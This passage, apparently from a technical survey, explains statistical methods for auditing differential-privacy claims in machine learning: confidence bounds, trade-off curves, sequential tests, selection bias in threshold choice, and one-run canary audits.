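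The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs. It has the same problem with zeros, because if the observed runs contain no false positives, every resample will also contain none.

The Katz-log interval treats the logarithm of TPR/FPR as approximately normal. It needs fewer runs because it bounds the ratio directly. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) questions whether the interval is valid when δ is positive, because the relevant ratio is then (TPR − δ)/FPR. An earlier audit that used the interval set δ to zero.

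To compute a credible interval, an auditor starts with a prior distribution over the two error rates, updates it with the counts, and reports a range of ε that contains most of the resulting probability. If the prior is right, the interval's stated error rate holds on average over that prior, but it may not hold for a particular mechanism. Nasr and colleagues add that the calculation needs a numerical approximation whose effect on the bound is unclear.

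Koskela and Mohammadi (2024) demonstrate the numerical problem in *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation*. They simulated Gaussian noise of scale 0.30 with a canary sampled a quarter of the time. At some cut-offs, two integration programs falsely indicated with high confidence that the leak was at least as large as noise of scale 0.29 would allow.

The exact method is conservative, though. Dorseuil and colleagues simulated 10,000 audits in each of 12 settings, with Gaussian noise and a cut-off fixed in advance. At a nominal error level of 5%, the lower bound exceeded the true value in at most 0.29% of audits. About 0.28% would be expected if both rates are equally uncertain, because their combined error must then reach 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard deviations. A better method could certify a higher lower bound from the same counts, but an auditor who wants to claim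 a violation can't assume that an approximate interval does so while keeping the error rate within 5%.

### Densities and divergences

A single cut-off discards most of the information in the attack's scores. An auditor can instead estimate the two score distributions and measure how far apart they are, but this method also counts chance differences between the estimates as leakage.

Suppose an auditor sorts 1,000 scores from each dataset into 100 equally likely bins. Even if the canary has no effect, the two histograms will differ by about 0.18 in total variation, which is the largest difference in probability over all sets of bins. A mechanism with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 allows a difference of at most 0.05.

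Koskela and Mohammadi give a correction that holds in finite samples. With 100 bins, it subtracts 0.63 from the measured difference after 1,000 runs and 0.06 after 100,000, so this audit is valid but needs many runs. They also use the histograms to estimate the curve that shows how the attack's two error rates trade off at every cut-off. They acknowledge that their confidence bound for the whole curve is not rigorous, but they expect the effect to be small.

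Other audits measure Rényi divergence, which many accountants use to add up the privacy loss over training steps. For output distributions P and Q and an order α above 1, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = ln(E_Q[(P/Q)^α])/(α − 1).

*Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Kim, Varshney and Alabi, 2026) proves a lower confidence bound that subtracts ln(1/β)/(α − 1) from the estimate, where β is the error level and α is the Rényi order. For β = 5% and α = 2, the subtraction is 3.0, regardless of the number of runs. It is larger at lower orders, and the paper's experiments go no higher than α = 2 because the estimates become unreliable above that.

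That bound also assumes the auditor knows the true ratio P/Q, which in practice a neural network has to estimate. Kim and colleagues prove separate finite-sample intervals for networks from a restricted class, so an auditor would need to show that its network belongs to that class. Even a valid finding of a violation refutes only a claim of Rényi differential privacy, because a mechanism that publishes everything with probability δ has infinite Rényi divergence but can still satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

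Some black-box tools ignore rare outputs to avoid unreliable estimates. *Curator Attack* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a dishonest data holder can exploit this. Suppose a program prints the canary's record with probability 0.005 and otherwise reveals nothing about it. With δ = 0, no finite ε holds for this program. But if a tool considers only sets of outputs that have a probability of at least 0.01 without the canary, the canary's presence can raise that probability by a factor of at most 1.495. The highest lower bound the tool can find for ε is therefore about 0.40, so it would not reject a false claim of ε = 0.5.

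All four tools in their study missed violations, and one of them, Delta-Siege, also rejected valid claims. (They call these rejections "false negatives", because in their paper a "positive" is an audit that accepts the claim.) Their conclusion that ignoring small probabilities makes black-box auditing "essentially flawed" is too pessimistic about rare outputs that do appear in the sample. In 10,000 runs per dataset, the program above would print the record about 50 times with the canary and never without it. If the attack answers "member" whenever the record appears, exact limits give ε ≥ 2.31. But no black-box test can detect an output that never occurs in the runs.

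### Auditing the whole trade-off curve

A single pair (ε, δ) describes Gaussian noise only crudely, so an auditor can get a tighter lower bound from the same runs by testing against the full curve of error rates that the noise permits.

The earlier example, one training step on the full dataset with noise equal to the clipping threshold, has ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The attack's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are centred at 0 without the canary and 1 with it. With a cut-off of 0.5, 1,000 runs per dataset give about 309 false positives and 309 misses. The upper limit on each error rate is then 33.9%, and the usual formula gives a lower bound on ε of only 0.67. Even the best cut-off would typically give a lower bound of only about 1.4.

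A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if its outputs on neighbouring datasets are at least as hard to tell apart as two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centres μ apart. If a and b are the upper limits on the FPR and the miss rate, then

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − Φ⁻¹(b),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The 309 errors of each kind give μ ≥ 0.83. To convert this to ε, the auditor solves

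δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

which gives ε ≥ 3.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. In a similar experiment, Nasr and colleagues got a tight bound from 1,000 observations this way, whereas the usual formula needed 100 million.

The gain comes from using common errors to infer rare ones, so the conversion to ε is valid only if the noise is Gaussian. It fails for the randomised-response survey, which has an ε of 1.10. The obvious attack has an FPR and a miss rate of 25% each. Those rates give μ = 1.35, which converts to ε = 6.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so an auditor who reported this value would raise a false alarm.

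Testing a claim about μ does not require that assumption. Suppose the training program should satisfy μ = 1 but adds half the intended noise, so its true μ is 2. In 50 runs on each dataset, the halfway cut-off gives about 8 errors of each kind. The upper confidence limit on each error rate is then 29.1%, so μ ≥ 1.10, which refutes the claimed noise level whatever distribution the noise has. With 50 runs, the usual formula could not give a lower bound on ε above 2.57, so it could not refute a claim of ε = 4.38.

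For DP-SGD with sampled batches, the plain Gaussian curve is wrong because the canary is absent from most steps. In the simulation with noise of 0.30, Koskela and Mohammadi found that the estimate of μ depended heavily on the cut-off. An auditor should instead compute the curve from the claimed noise, sampling rate and number of steps, as Nasr and colleagues do with a numerical accountant. If the point (a, b) lies below that curve, the program does not provide the privacy that its stated settings imply. The developer's (ε, δ) claim may still hold, because it is only one of the guarantees that the curve implies.

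### Looking at results as they arrive

Stopping an audit as soon as the claim looks false saves compute, but checking after every run invalidates the stated confidence level, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* simulates analysts who repeat a 5% test after every new observation when the null hypothesis is true. After 200 observations, about 24% of them have wrongly rejected it, and if they continue indefinitely, all of them eventually will.

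An auditor who wants to check the results only a few times can plan the checks and split the allowed error among them, for example 1% for each of five checks. To check after every run, the auditor needs a sequential test.

One such test works like a series of bets against the claim. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and runs the mechanism once on each dataset. Let A₁ be 1 if the attack answers "member" for the run with the canary and 0 otherwise, and define A₀ in the same way for the run without it. After each pair of runs, the auditor multiplies the stake by

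1 + λ(A₁ − e^ε · A₀ − δ),

where λ is small enough to keep the stake from going negative. If the claim is true, the average of the expression in brackets is at most zero, so the stake cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The auditor can look after every pair and report a violation at 95% confidence if the stake reaches 20.

For ε = 1 and λ = 0.2, a true positive multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a false positive by about 0.46. Seventeen true positives with no false positives are enough to reject the claim. After 25 true positives and 5 false ones in separate pairs, the stake is only 1.9.

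In *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed attack rule with a function learned during the test. Each bet uses only earlier outputs, so the guarantee still holds. They tested four faulty programs for publishing a mean with a claimed ε of 0.01. The test detected the violation in three programs in every trial, after fewer than 350 observations on average, and in the fourth in 85% of trials. A previous test with a fixed sample size had missed two of the four even with 500,000 observations.

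The method is much weaker at larger ε. At ε = 0.1, it caught the fourth program in only 5% of trials, and González and colleagues report difficulty above about ε = 0.6. This is because the test compares average differences between the outputs with √2 times the sharpest bound on membership advantage, so it has the same weakness at low false positive rates as membership advantage.

The test in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* uses the whole trade-off curve instead. On the same kind of noisy mean, it needed roughly 10% to 25% as many samples at small ε, and it also detected faulty programs at larger ε. However, its error control relies on a Gaussian approximation to the accumulating evidence, whereas the betting test relies on Ville's inequality, which holds exactly after any number of runs. The betting test therefore gives the safer claim when a violation is found after only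 a few dozen runs.

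## Choosing the threshold and the canary on separate data

Clopper–Pearson limits keep their stated confidence only if the auditor fixes the attack rule before seeing the scores it will be tested on. Most attacks give each output a score and classify the output as a member when the score is above a threshold. An auditor with a thousand scores can try hundreds of thresholds and report whichever gives the largest lower bound on ε. That threshold gives the largest bound partly by chance, so the bound exceeds the true ε more often than its confidence level allows, which statisticians call selection bias.

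### Three thresholds and twenty runs

Suppose a program ignores the canary, and an auditor runs it ten times with the canary and ten times without. Every ordering of the 20 scores is equally likely. The auditor sets the threshold just below the fourth-highest score and reports a leak if all four scores above it come from runs with the canary. This happens by chance in 4.3% of audits, so the test stays within a 5% error level.

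Now suppose the auditor also tries two other thresholds. One lies just below the tenth-highest score, and the auditor reports a leak if at least eight of the ten scores above it come from runs with the canary, which happens by chance 1.2% of the time. The other lies just above the four lowest scores, and the auditor reports a leak if all four come from runs without the canary, which again happens by chance 4.3% of the time. Each test by itself has a false alarm rate below 5%, but the probability that at least one of the three raises a false alarm is 8.7%. If the auditor tries every possible threshold, still keeping each test below 5%, that probability rises to 12.3%.

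### More runs make it worse

Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect in the same simulated audits they used to test a fixed threshold. The scores came from two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart, so the true parameter was μ and thresholding the scores was the best possible attack. This time they reported the largest bound over all thresholds. The table gives the miscoverage at 95% confidence, which should be at most 5%.

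| True μ | 100 runs per dataset | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 15.3% |

In the worst setting, almost one in five correct mechanisms would have looked faulty, compared with fewer than one in 300 with a fixed threshold. Even at a 99% confidence level, miscoverage reached 3.0%, when only 1% was allowed.

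With few runs, the Clopper–Pearson limits are conservative enough to hide the bias. At μ = 4 and 100 runs, the audit could not have raised a false alarm, because even an attack with no errors would have given a lower bound of only 3.59.

More runs narrow the confidence limits and the chance fluctuations at the same rate, so the risk of a false alarm at any one threshold stays roughly the same. The number of distinct thresholds grows, however, from at most 200 with 100 runs per dataset to at most 20,000 with 10,000. Although neighbouring thresholds give almost the same result, a larger sample also reaches further into the tails, where a few extreme scores determine the bound. Each new stretch of tail adds a nearly independent chance of a false alarm. The typical excess shrinks as the sample grows, but miscoverage measures only how often the bound is too high, and an auditor checking a claim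 will report a violation however small the excess.

### "Every threshold gives the same bound"

Some auditors have defended the practice with an argument from Nasr and colleagues. Suppose the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, centred at 0 without the canary and at 1 with it. For a threshold z, Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) = z/σ, where FPR is the false positive rate, and Φ⁻¹(miss rate) = (z − 1)/σ. The estimate of μ is the first minus the second, which is 1/σ for every z. If every threshold gives the same estimate, searching for the best one seems harmless.

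The calculation is correct for the true error rates, but an auditor has only estimates from a sample. With μ = 1 and 1,000 runs per dataset, the estimate at the halfway threshold has a standard error of about 0.06, and estimates at other thresholds err by different amounts. An auditor who reports the largest bound selects the most favourable of these errors. If every threshold has the same true value, searching can raise the bound only by luck, so the auditor might as well fix a threshold in advance. The simulations of Dorseuil and colleagues used exactly the Gaussian scores that the argument assumes.

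Nasr and colleagues write that a bound computed this way is "technically not valid" but that the practice has become common, and they follow it. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, also say that the threshold must come from separate observations, but they then cite the Gaussian argument and choose the threshold on the same observations they use to compute the bound.

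### What happens to published audits

Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced the main experiments of six papers and recomputed the bounds from the same scores with valid methods. In the five that had chosen the threshold or the number of guesses on the scored data, the best valid bound was 5% to 93% lower. These are three of the results, averaged over 16 repetitions:

| Audit | Claimed ε | Bound with selection | Best valid bound | Change |
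|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −93% |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 | −21% |
| *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 | −5% |

The averages are all below the claimed ε, which helps to explain why the bias went unnoticed for so long. But the first row includes at least one false alarm. Its 16 lower bounds have an average of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.62. Sixteen numbers between 0 and 1 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.52, so at least one repetition must have given a lower bound above the claimed ε of 1.

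Dorseuil and colleagues report in their abstract that the earlier audits exceed their theoretical limits up to four times as often as they should. That figure comes from the Gaussian simulations. They did not measure miscoverage for the real models, because the true parameter is unknown.

Selection bias accounts for only part of the drop. The valid methods are conservative, with a miscoverage of at most 0.42% in the simulations, and Dorseuil and colleagues say that this explains part of the gap but do not estimate how much. The sixth paper, by Jagielski and colleagues, gives some sense of scale, because it had already used a valid method, and replacing that with a different valid method raised its bounds by 16% to 40%. The recomputation also does not include a threshold fixed in advance, which would have allowed every score to be used without correction. For the nearly Gaussian scores of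 Nasr and colleagues, that might have preserved much more of the original bound.

Dorseuil and colleagues sort earlier work as follows:

- Affected: Nasr and colleagues, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, the hidden-state audit in the table, *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2023) and *CANIFE* (2023). Two papers on one-run audits are also affected, because they chose the number of guesses in the same way: Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, and Mahloujifar and colleagues, in *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (2025).
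- Unaffected because they chose the threshold on separate data: Jagielski and colleagues, *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2022), *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022), *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning* (2024) and *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (2025).
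- Unaffected because they choose no threshold: *Let's Ask Gauss*, and Koskela and Mohammadi.
- Unclear: the 2021 audit by Nasr and colleagues, *It's Our Loss* and *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*.

Annamalai and colleagues judge the 2021 audit more harshly, listing it among those whose confidence intervals are invalid for this kind of reason. Annamalai and Papernot, two of Dorseuil's co-authors, are among the critics and also co-wrote audits on that list.

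The affected bounds are still useful estimates of leakage, but they can mislead readers about how close an attack comes to the theoretical limit. For claims of ε = 4 and above, Nasr and colleagues' bounds are 78% to 88% of the claimed value with selection and 46% to 75% without it.

### Five valid methods

In the formulas below, n is the number of runs per dataset and γ is the audit's error level, such as 5%. The audit splits γ equally between the false positive rate and the miss rate.

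The simplest method is to fix the threshold in advance and use the Clopper–Pearson limits unchanged. The auditor does not need to know the scale of the scores, because it is equally valid to choose k in advance and set the threshold so that exactly k of the runs without the canary score above it. This method suits an auditor who knows the shape of the noise, and it weakens the lower bound on ε only if the guess is poor. The loss can be large when the auditor computes ε directly from the error rates. Nasr and colleagues worked out the best threshold for unlimited data, but with 5,000 observations it gave a lower bound of zero because too few scores lay beyond it.

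An auditor who doesn't know where to look can hold out some of the runs, choose the threshold on them, and compute the bound from the rest. Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 models with the poisoned points and 500 without just to choose the threshold, then tested it on another 500 of each. The held-out runs are not included in the final count, and the threshold chosen on them is uncertain. Choosing the threshold with the largest confidence bound on the held-out runs works better than choosing the one with the largest raw ratio of TPR to FPR, which often comes from a few lucky scores. In the recomputation for a claimed ε of 4, this change raised the average bound from 0.69 to 0.79.

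The union bound lets the auditor use every run for both purposes. The auditor lists m thresholds before seeing any scores and divides the error level among them. If x of the n runs without the canary score above a threshold, the upper limit on its false positive rate is

BETA.INV(1 − γ/(2m), x + 1, n − x),

and the same formula with the number of misses limits the miss rate. All the limits then hold together with probability at least 1 − γ, so the auditor can report the best of the m results. This works well for a short list. The thresholds may depend on each other in any way, but the list must not come from the scores.

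The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every threshold at once, with no list. With probability at least 1 − γ/2, every threshold satisfies

true FPR ≤ observed FPR + √(ln(2/γ)/(2n)),

and the miss rate has the same limit. For 1,000 runs and γ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points everywhere. That is only slightly wider than Clopper–Pearson when the error rate is near 50%, but when there are no errors Clopper–Pearson needs just 0.37 points. DKW therefore suits audits that estimate μ from common errors. It is hopeless for a direct test of a large ε. To refute a claim of ε = 8 in this way, even a perfect attack would need about 16 million runs per dataset, compared with 11,000 for a fixed threshold.

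Newer work offers alternatives for the whole curve of error rates. *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (2025) constructs a confidence band that is valid for finite samples. *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) gives a band whose width varies with the error rate, and it applies to any suitable family of output sets the auditor specifies, not only thresholds. The auditor needs this band's upper edge to claim a violation, and that edge is valid even if the family omits the best attack. The lower edge, which would limit what any attack could achieve, is valid only if the family includes the best attack.

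In K-fold selection, the auditor divides the runs into K equal parts. For each part, the auditor chooses a threshold on that part and computes a bound from the other K − 1 parts at error level γ/K. The auditor then reports the largest of the K bounds. With K = 5 and γ = 5%, each bound uses 80% of the runs at 99% confidence.

The next table compares the lower bounds for 1,000 runs per dataset and γ = 5%. The middle column gives the largest lower bound on ε that a perfect attack could establish. The last column gives the lower bound on μ when 30.9% of the answers are wrong on each dataset, as is typical at the halfway threshold when μ is 1.

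| Method | Largest possible bound on ε | Bound on μ at 30.9% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 5.60 | 0.83 |
| Half the runs held out | 4.91 | 0.76 |
| Union bound, 10 thresholds | 5.11 | 0.76 |
| Union bound, 100 thresholds | 4.79 | 0.70 |
| DKW | 3.10 | 0.76 |
| K-fold, K = 5 | 5.01 | 0.75 |

These figures leave out the auditor's gain from a better threshold, which can easily outweigh the loss. In the recomputed multi-run audits, K-fold and DKW gave the best valid bounds. In the one-run audits, K-fold and holding out gave the best valid bounds. DKW does not apply there because it requires independent scores, and scores from one model are not independent. K-fold was first or second every time, so Dorseuil and colleagues suggest it as the default.

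The auditor must also choose the method before seeing the scores. If the auditor computes four bounds with four valid methods and reports the largest, the error level can be as high as 20%, because the reported bound is too high if any of the four is. The "best valid bound" column in the earlier table has this flaw, so it is useful for comparing methods, but an auditor could not certify its numbers.

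### Choices that may depend on the data

The betting test of González and colleagues avoids selection bias even though its attack rule changes during the audit, because it chooses each bet using only earlier outputs. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies the same principle to auditors who decide what to test next as results come in, and the error level holds no matter when they stop.

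For one-run audits, Steinke and colleagues prove a version of their bound that lets the auditor choose how many guesses to make after seeing the scores but before learning which canaries were in the data. Bias arises when the auditor counts the correct guesses first and then keeps whichever number of guesses gives the largest bound. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports a method that does not require tuning this number.

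### Canaries, attacks, checkpoints and settings

The same bias arises whenever the auditor tries several versions of an audit and reports the most successful. Nasr and colleagues, for example, compared three kinds of canary gradient: one with a single non-zero entry, one with all entries equal, and one drawn at random. They also compared using the same gradient at every step with using a new one each time. The differences were small enough that chance could strongly affect which version did best. If an auditor tested all six combinations, each at the 5% level, and reported the best, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 30%.

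The easiest solution is a pilot study. The auditor uses some runs to choose the canary, the attack, the checkpoint, the training settings and the threshold, then writes down the choices and starts again with fresh runs. The final audit is then a single test, so it needs no correction for the number of versions the pilot compared. Annamalai and De Cristofaro kept one of their choices, the starting weights, separate in this way. They used half of the image data to prepare weights that would make the canary stand out, and ran the private training on the other half.

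Runs are no longer fresh once the auditor has seen the result. If the final audit finds no violation, and the auditor improves the attack and scores the same runs again, those runs have influenced the choice of attack. The auditor then needs to correct the second bound or compute it on new runs.

If a pilot would take too much compute, the union bound can cover these choices too. Ten checkpoints, four attacks and five thresholds make 200 combinations. With 1,000 runs per dataset, correcting for all of them lowers the largest possible bound on ε modestly, from 5.60 to 4.71. The correction has to count every combination the auditor would have been willing to report. The auditor can test different checkpoints and attacks on the same runs, but has to do new runs for each new canary.

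### A hundred audits and five announcements

Selection can also happen after a series of valid audits. Suppose an organisation audits 100 correct mechanisms, each once, at an error level of 5%. It should expect up to five false alarms. If the audits are independent and each has exactly a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 99.4%. If the organisation then announces only the audits whose bound exceeded the claim, it would publish about five false violations, each with a correct statement of 95% confidence.

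Exact limits usually produce fewer false alarms than this. Dorseuil and colleagues measured a miscoverage of about 0.3% for a fixed threshold. At that rate, 100 audits would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false alarm. If the auditors picked the best threshold on the scored data, they could expect as many as 19 false alarms.

The proportion of announcements that are false also depends on how many mechanisms are faulty. If 10 of the 100 are faulty and the audits detect half of them, the organisation announces five real violations and, on average, up to 4.5 false ones.

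The organisation can keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole series below 5% by running each audit at an error level of 0.05%. Each audit then needs about 2.25 times as many runs for the largest ε it can establish to stay the same. A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of announced violations that are false. The organisation can also repeat each flagged audit on fresh runs with the same rule. A correct mechanism fails two independent audits at the 5% level at most once in 400 times, so the expected number of false alarms among 100 audits falls from five to 0.25.

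The confidence level reported with a single violation does not account for the other mechanisms, canaries and attacks the auditor tried. Anyone judging the violation should therefore ask how many were tried, including those that showed no violation.

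## Many canaries in a single training run

A multi-run audit can need thousands of training runs, which is often impractical for a large model. Auditors therefore put many canaries into one model and score each separately, which gives thousands of scores from a single training run. But the same draw of training noise affects all of those scores, so an auditor who treats them as independent can report a large leak when the mechanism leaks nothing.

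### Two runs counted as two thousand

Suppose a mechanism ignores its data and publishes one random number, equally likely to be positive or negative, so its ε is 0. An auditor runs it once with 1,000 canaries in the data and once with all 1,000 left out. Every canary's score is the published number, and the attack answers "member" when the score is above the median, which is zero.

In one audit in four, the number is positive in the first run and negative in the second, so the attack labels all 1,000 members and all 1,000 non-members correctly. Clopper–Pearson limits that treat the canaries as independent then give ε ≥ 5.60 at 95% confidence. With 100,000 canaries, the same coincidence would still happen in one audit in four, but the limits would give ε ≥ 10.21.

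This false alarm comes from counting 1,000 observations per dataset when the auditor has only one. With one run per dataset, the exact limits give a lower bound of zero. Group privacy doesn't explain the false alarm, because at ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data, however many records differ.

Steinke and colleagues trace the practice of attacking many examples per model to a 2021 paper, and say it had no theoretical justification because the error rates did not come from independent samples. One safe alternative is to test each canary separately. *Canaries in the Bank* tests five canaries, gives each a fifth of the 5% error level, and splits that 1% among four confidence limits. This is valid however strongly the five results depend on each other, but it does not combine the evidence from different canaries.

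### One coin per canary

Steinke and colleagues found a way to pool them. Their audit has five steps:

1. Choose m canaries and the number of guesses, r.
2. Toss a fair coin for each canary, and include it in the data if the coin lands heads.
3. Run the mechanism once.
4. Score every canary. Label the highest-scoring ones "member" and the lowest-scoring ones "non-member", making r guesses in all, and abstain on the rest.
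5. Compare the guesses with the coins and count how many are right.

If the mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, then for every v, the probability of v or more correct guesses is at most the probability that a binomial variable with r trials and success rate e^ε/(1 + e^ε) is v or more.

To prove this, Steinke and colleagues treat the output as fixed and the coins as unknown, then reveal the coins one at a time. The next coin decides between two datasets that differ in one record, so the output is at most e^ε times as likely under one result as under the other. (The coins still to come are equally random in both cases, so averaging over them does not change this factor.) Because the coin is fair, Bayes' rule implies that the guess about it is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit holds whatever the earlier coins were, so earlier correct guesses cannot raise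 it. Adding up the correct guesses gives the binomial limit.

The scores may depend on each other in any way, because the proof uses only the randomness of the coins. In the pure-noise example, every canary would still get the same score and the same label, but about half the coins would land heads, so about half the guesses would be right.

At ε = 1 the success rate is 73.1%. With 100 guesses, the binomial probability of 80 or more successes is 7.2%, and of 81 or more it is 4.4%, so the auditor needs 81 correct guesses to reject the claim at the 5% level. For v correct guesses out of r, the lower bound at 95% confidence is

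ε ≥ ln(p/(1 − p)), where p = BETA.INV(0.05, v, r − v + 1).

For 81 correct guesses out of 100, this gives 1.01, while the uncorrected estimate is ln(81/19) = 1.45. A perfect score gives 3.49 with 100 guesses and 5.81 with 1,000. To refute ε = 8, the auditor needs at least 8,932 guesses even if every one is correct, but they can all come from one training run.

### The price of δ

When δ is positive, the probability of v or more correct guesses is at most

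f(v) + 2mδ · max over i of (f(v − i) − f(v))/i,

where f(v) is the binomial probability of v or more successes and i runs from 1 to m. The extra term grows with the number of canaries m, including those on which the auditor abstains.

Suppose the auditor again gets 81 of 100 guesses right, with δ = 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 canaries, the limit rises only from 4.4% to 4.5%, and the auditor can still reject ε = 1. With 10,000 canaries, the limit is 5.8%, which is too high to reject ε = 1. With 100,000, the auditor could not reject it even if all 100 guesses were right.

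The extra term allows for mechanisms that concentrate their small failure probability in a few disastrous runs. Steinke and colleagues construct one that, given 100,000 canaries, picks 100 at random and answers only for those. In 1% of runs it reveals the true status of all 100, and in the others it uses randomised response with ε = 1. Any particular canary is exposed with probability 100/100,000 × 1% = 10⁻⁵, as δ allows, yet in 1% of runs an auditor who guesses about the chosen 100 will be right every time. Steinke and colleagues do not expect real training to behave like this, but they know of no general way to rule it out, so an auditor who drops the extra term needs a proof about the particular mechanism.

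### When canaries share a coin

The theorem requires independent coins, guesses made without knowledge of the coins, and a number of guesses that is either fixed in advance or chosen by a valid rule that uses only the scores. Each coin must also control a change to one record, of the kind the privacy claim covers. Including or excluding a canary tests an add/remove guarantee. For datasets of fixed size, Steinke and colleagues pair the canaries, use a coin to decide which of the two to include, and guess once per pair. The ε tested must then be the one for substitution, where one record replaces another.

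The table shows the effect of counting more guesses than there are coins. The mechanism ignores its data, and the auditor tests ε = 0 at the 5% level.

| Design | Guesses counted | Separate coins | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 canaries with a coin each | 100 | 100 | 4.4% |
| 50 pairs, one of each pair included, both counted | 100 | 50 | 10.1% |
| Ten records with ten copies each, one coin per record | 100 | 10 | 37.7% |
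| 100 canaries, same coins and same guesses in ten models | 1,000 | 100 | 30.9% |
| One coin for all 100 canaries, all labelled alike | 100 | 1 | 50% |

In the second row, the attack labels one of each pair "member" and the other "non-member", so its two guesses are either both right or both wrong. An attack based on loss can easily produce the result in the fourth row. Some pictures are easy for any model, so the attack labels them "member" every time. If most of the easy pictures happen to be in the training data, the results from all ten models will appear to show a leak.

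When ε is above zero, sharing coins also changes the limit on how accurate each guess can be. If one coin controls several records, only the weaker guarantee of group privacy applies. Ten models trained with the same coins can together leak up to 10ε about each canary. If the auditor tosses new coins for every model, each coin affects only one output, so all 1,000 guesses can count towards one test of ε.

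Duplicate canaries do not invalidate the audit if each copy has its own coin. Changing the outcome of one coin still adds or removes one record, so the theorem applies. However, the copies have identical scores, so the auditor cannot tell which of them were included, and the test loses power.

Including exactly 500 of 1,000 canaries is a less serious departure from flipping a separate coin for each one. The proof no longer works, because the first 999 memberships determine the last. For a mechanism that ignores its data, the number of correct guesses varies about as much as it would with separate coins, so the false alarm rate hardly changes. That may not hold for other mechanisms, and using separate coins takes no extra work.

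### Shadow models that give away the answer

Many strong attacks use shadow models, which the auditor trains to learn what scores a canary gets when it is in the training data and when it is not. In *PrivacyGuard*, Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) describe a Meta software library that includes such attacks. In one demonstration, they trained eight models on CIFAR-10, using each picture to train exactly four of them. One model was the target and the other seven were its shadow models.

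This design makes the target's membership predictable. A picture that is in three of the seven shadow datasets must be in the target's, and one that is in four cannot be. Someone who knew the shadow datasets could therefore label every picture correctly without looking at the target. The attack in the demonstration only compares scores, but a trained attack given the shadow memberships might learn the rule. An auditor can prevent this by tossing the target's coins separately from those of the shadow models.

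Even if each model has its own coins, the guesses can be dependent when the models take turns as the target. Suppose two models have independent coins, and the attack guesses that each canary has the same membership in the target as in the other model. Each guess is right half the time, but the two guesses about a canary are always both right or both wrong, so an auditor who pools them has the 10.1% false alarm rate of the paired design. The auditor can avoid this by counting guesses about only one model.

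### Resampling the canaries

PrivacyGuard offers two ways to turn scores into ε. The simpler one is a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws a random set of canaries with their scores, recomputes ε at up to 198 thresholds, and takes a 95% interval from the spread of the results.

The bootstrap captures variation from the choice of canaries but not from the training run, because every resample uses scores from the same model. In the example with two pure-noise runs, every resample would again have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the interval would have zero width, with ε at infinity. To measure the effect of the noise, the auditor would have to train again.

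Melis and colleagues say that the bootstrap assumes independent canaries and that one-run attacks break this assumption. For that reason, they also include a method by Mahloujifar and colleagues. Yet they demonstrate the bootstrap on the CIFAR-10 attacks, where all the scores come from one target model. The demonstration did not test a privacy claim, so no false accusation resulted.

The library's headline figure also can't support a claim of violation, because Melis and colleagues define this "empirical epsilon" as the largest *upper* end of the intervals over all thresholds. For one attack, the interval at a TPR of 1% ran from −0.75 to 1.76. It included zero, so it gave no evidence of a leak, but the headline figure would be at least 1.76. A developer might reasonably use that number as a cautious estimate of risk, but an auditor who treated it as a lower bound would wrongly reject a claim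 of ε = 1.

### Testing the whole curve in one run

The theorem of Steinke and colleagues is nearly exact for randomised response but loose for Gaussian noise. They simulated 100,000 canaries, each with its own Gaussian noise, at a true ε of 4.38 for δ = 10⁻⁵. The best result was 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510, which gave a lower bound of 2.68 on ε. The gap arises partly from the extra term for δ and partly from describing Gaussian noise with a single (ε, δ) pair.

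Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore test against the full trade-off curve, as some multi-run audits do. Their bounds are tighter, but *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* reports that a gap remains for Gaussian noise, even in an idealised setting.

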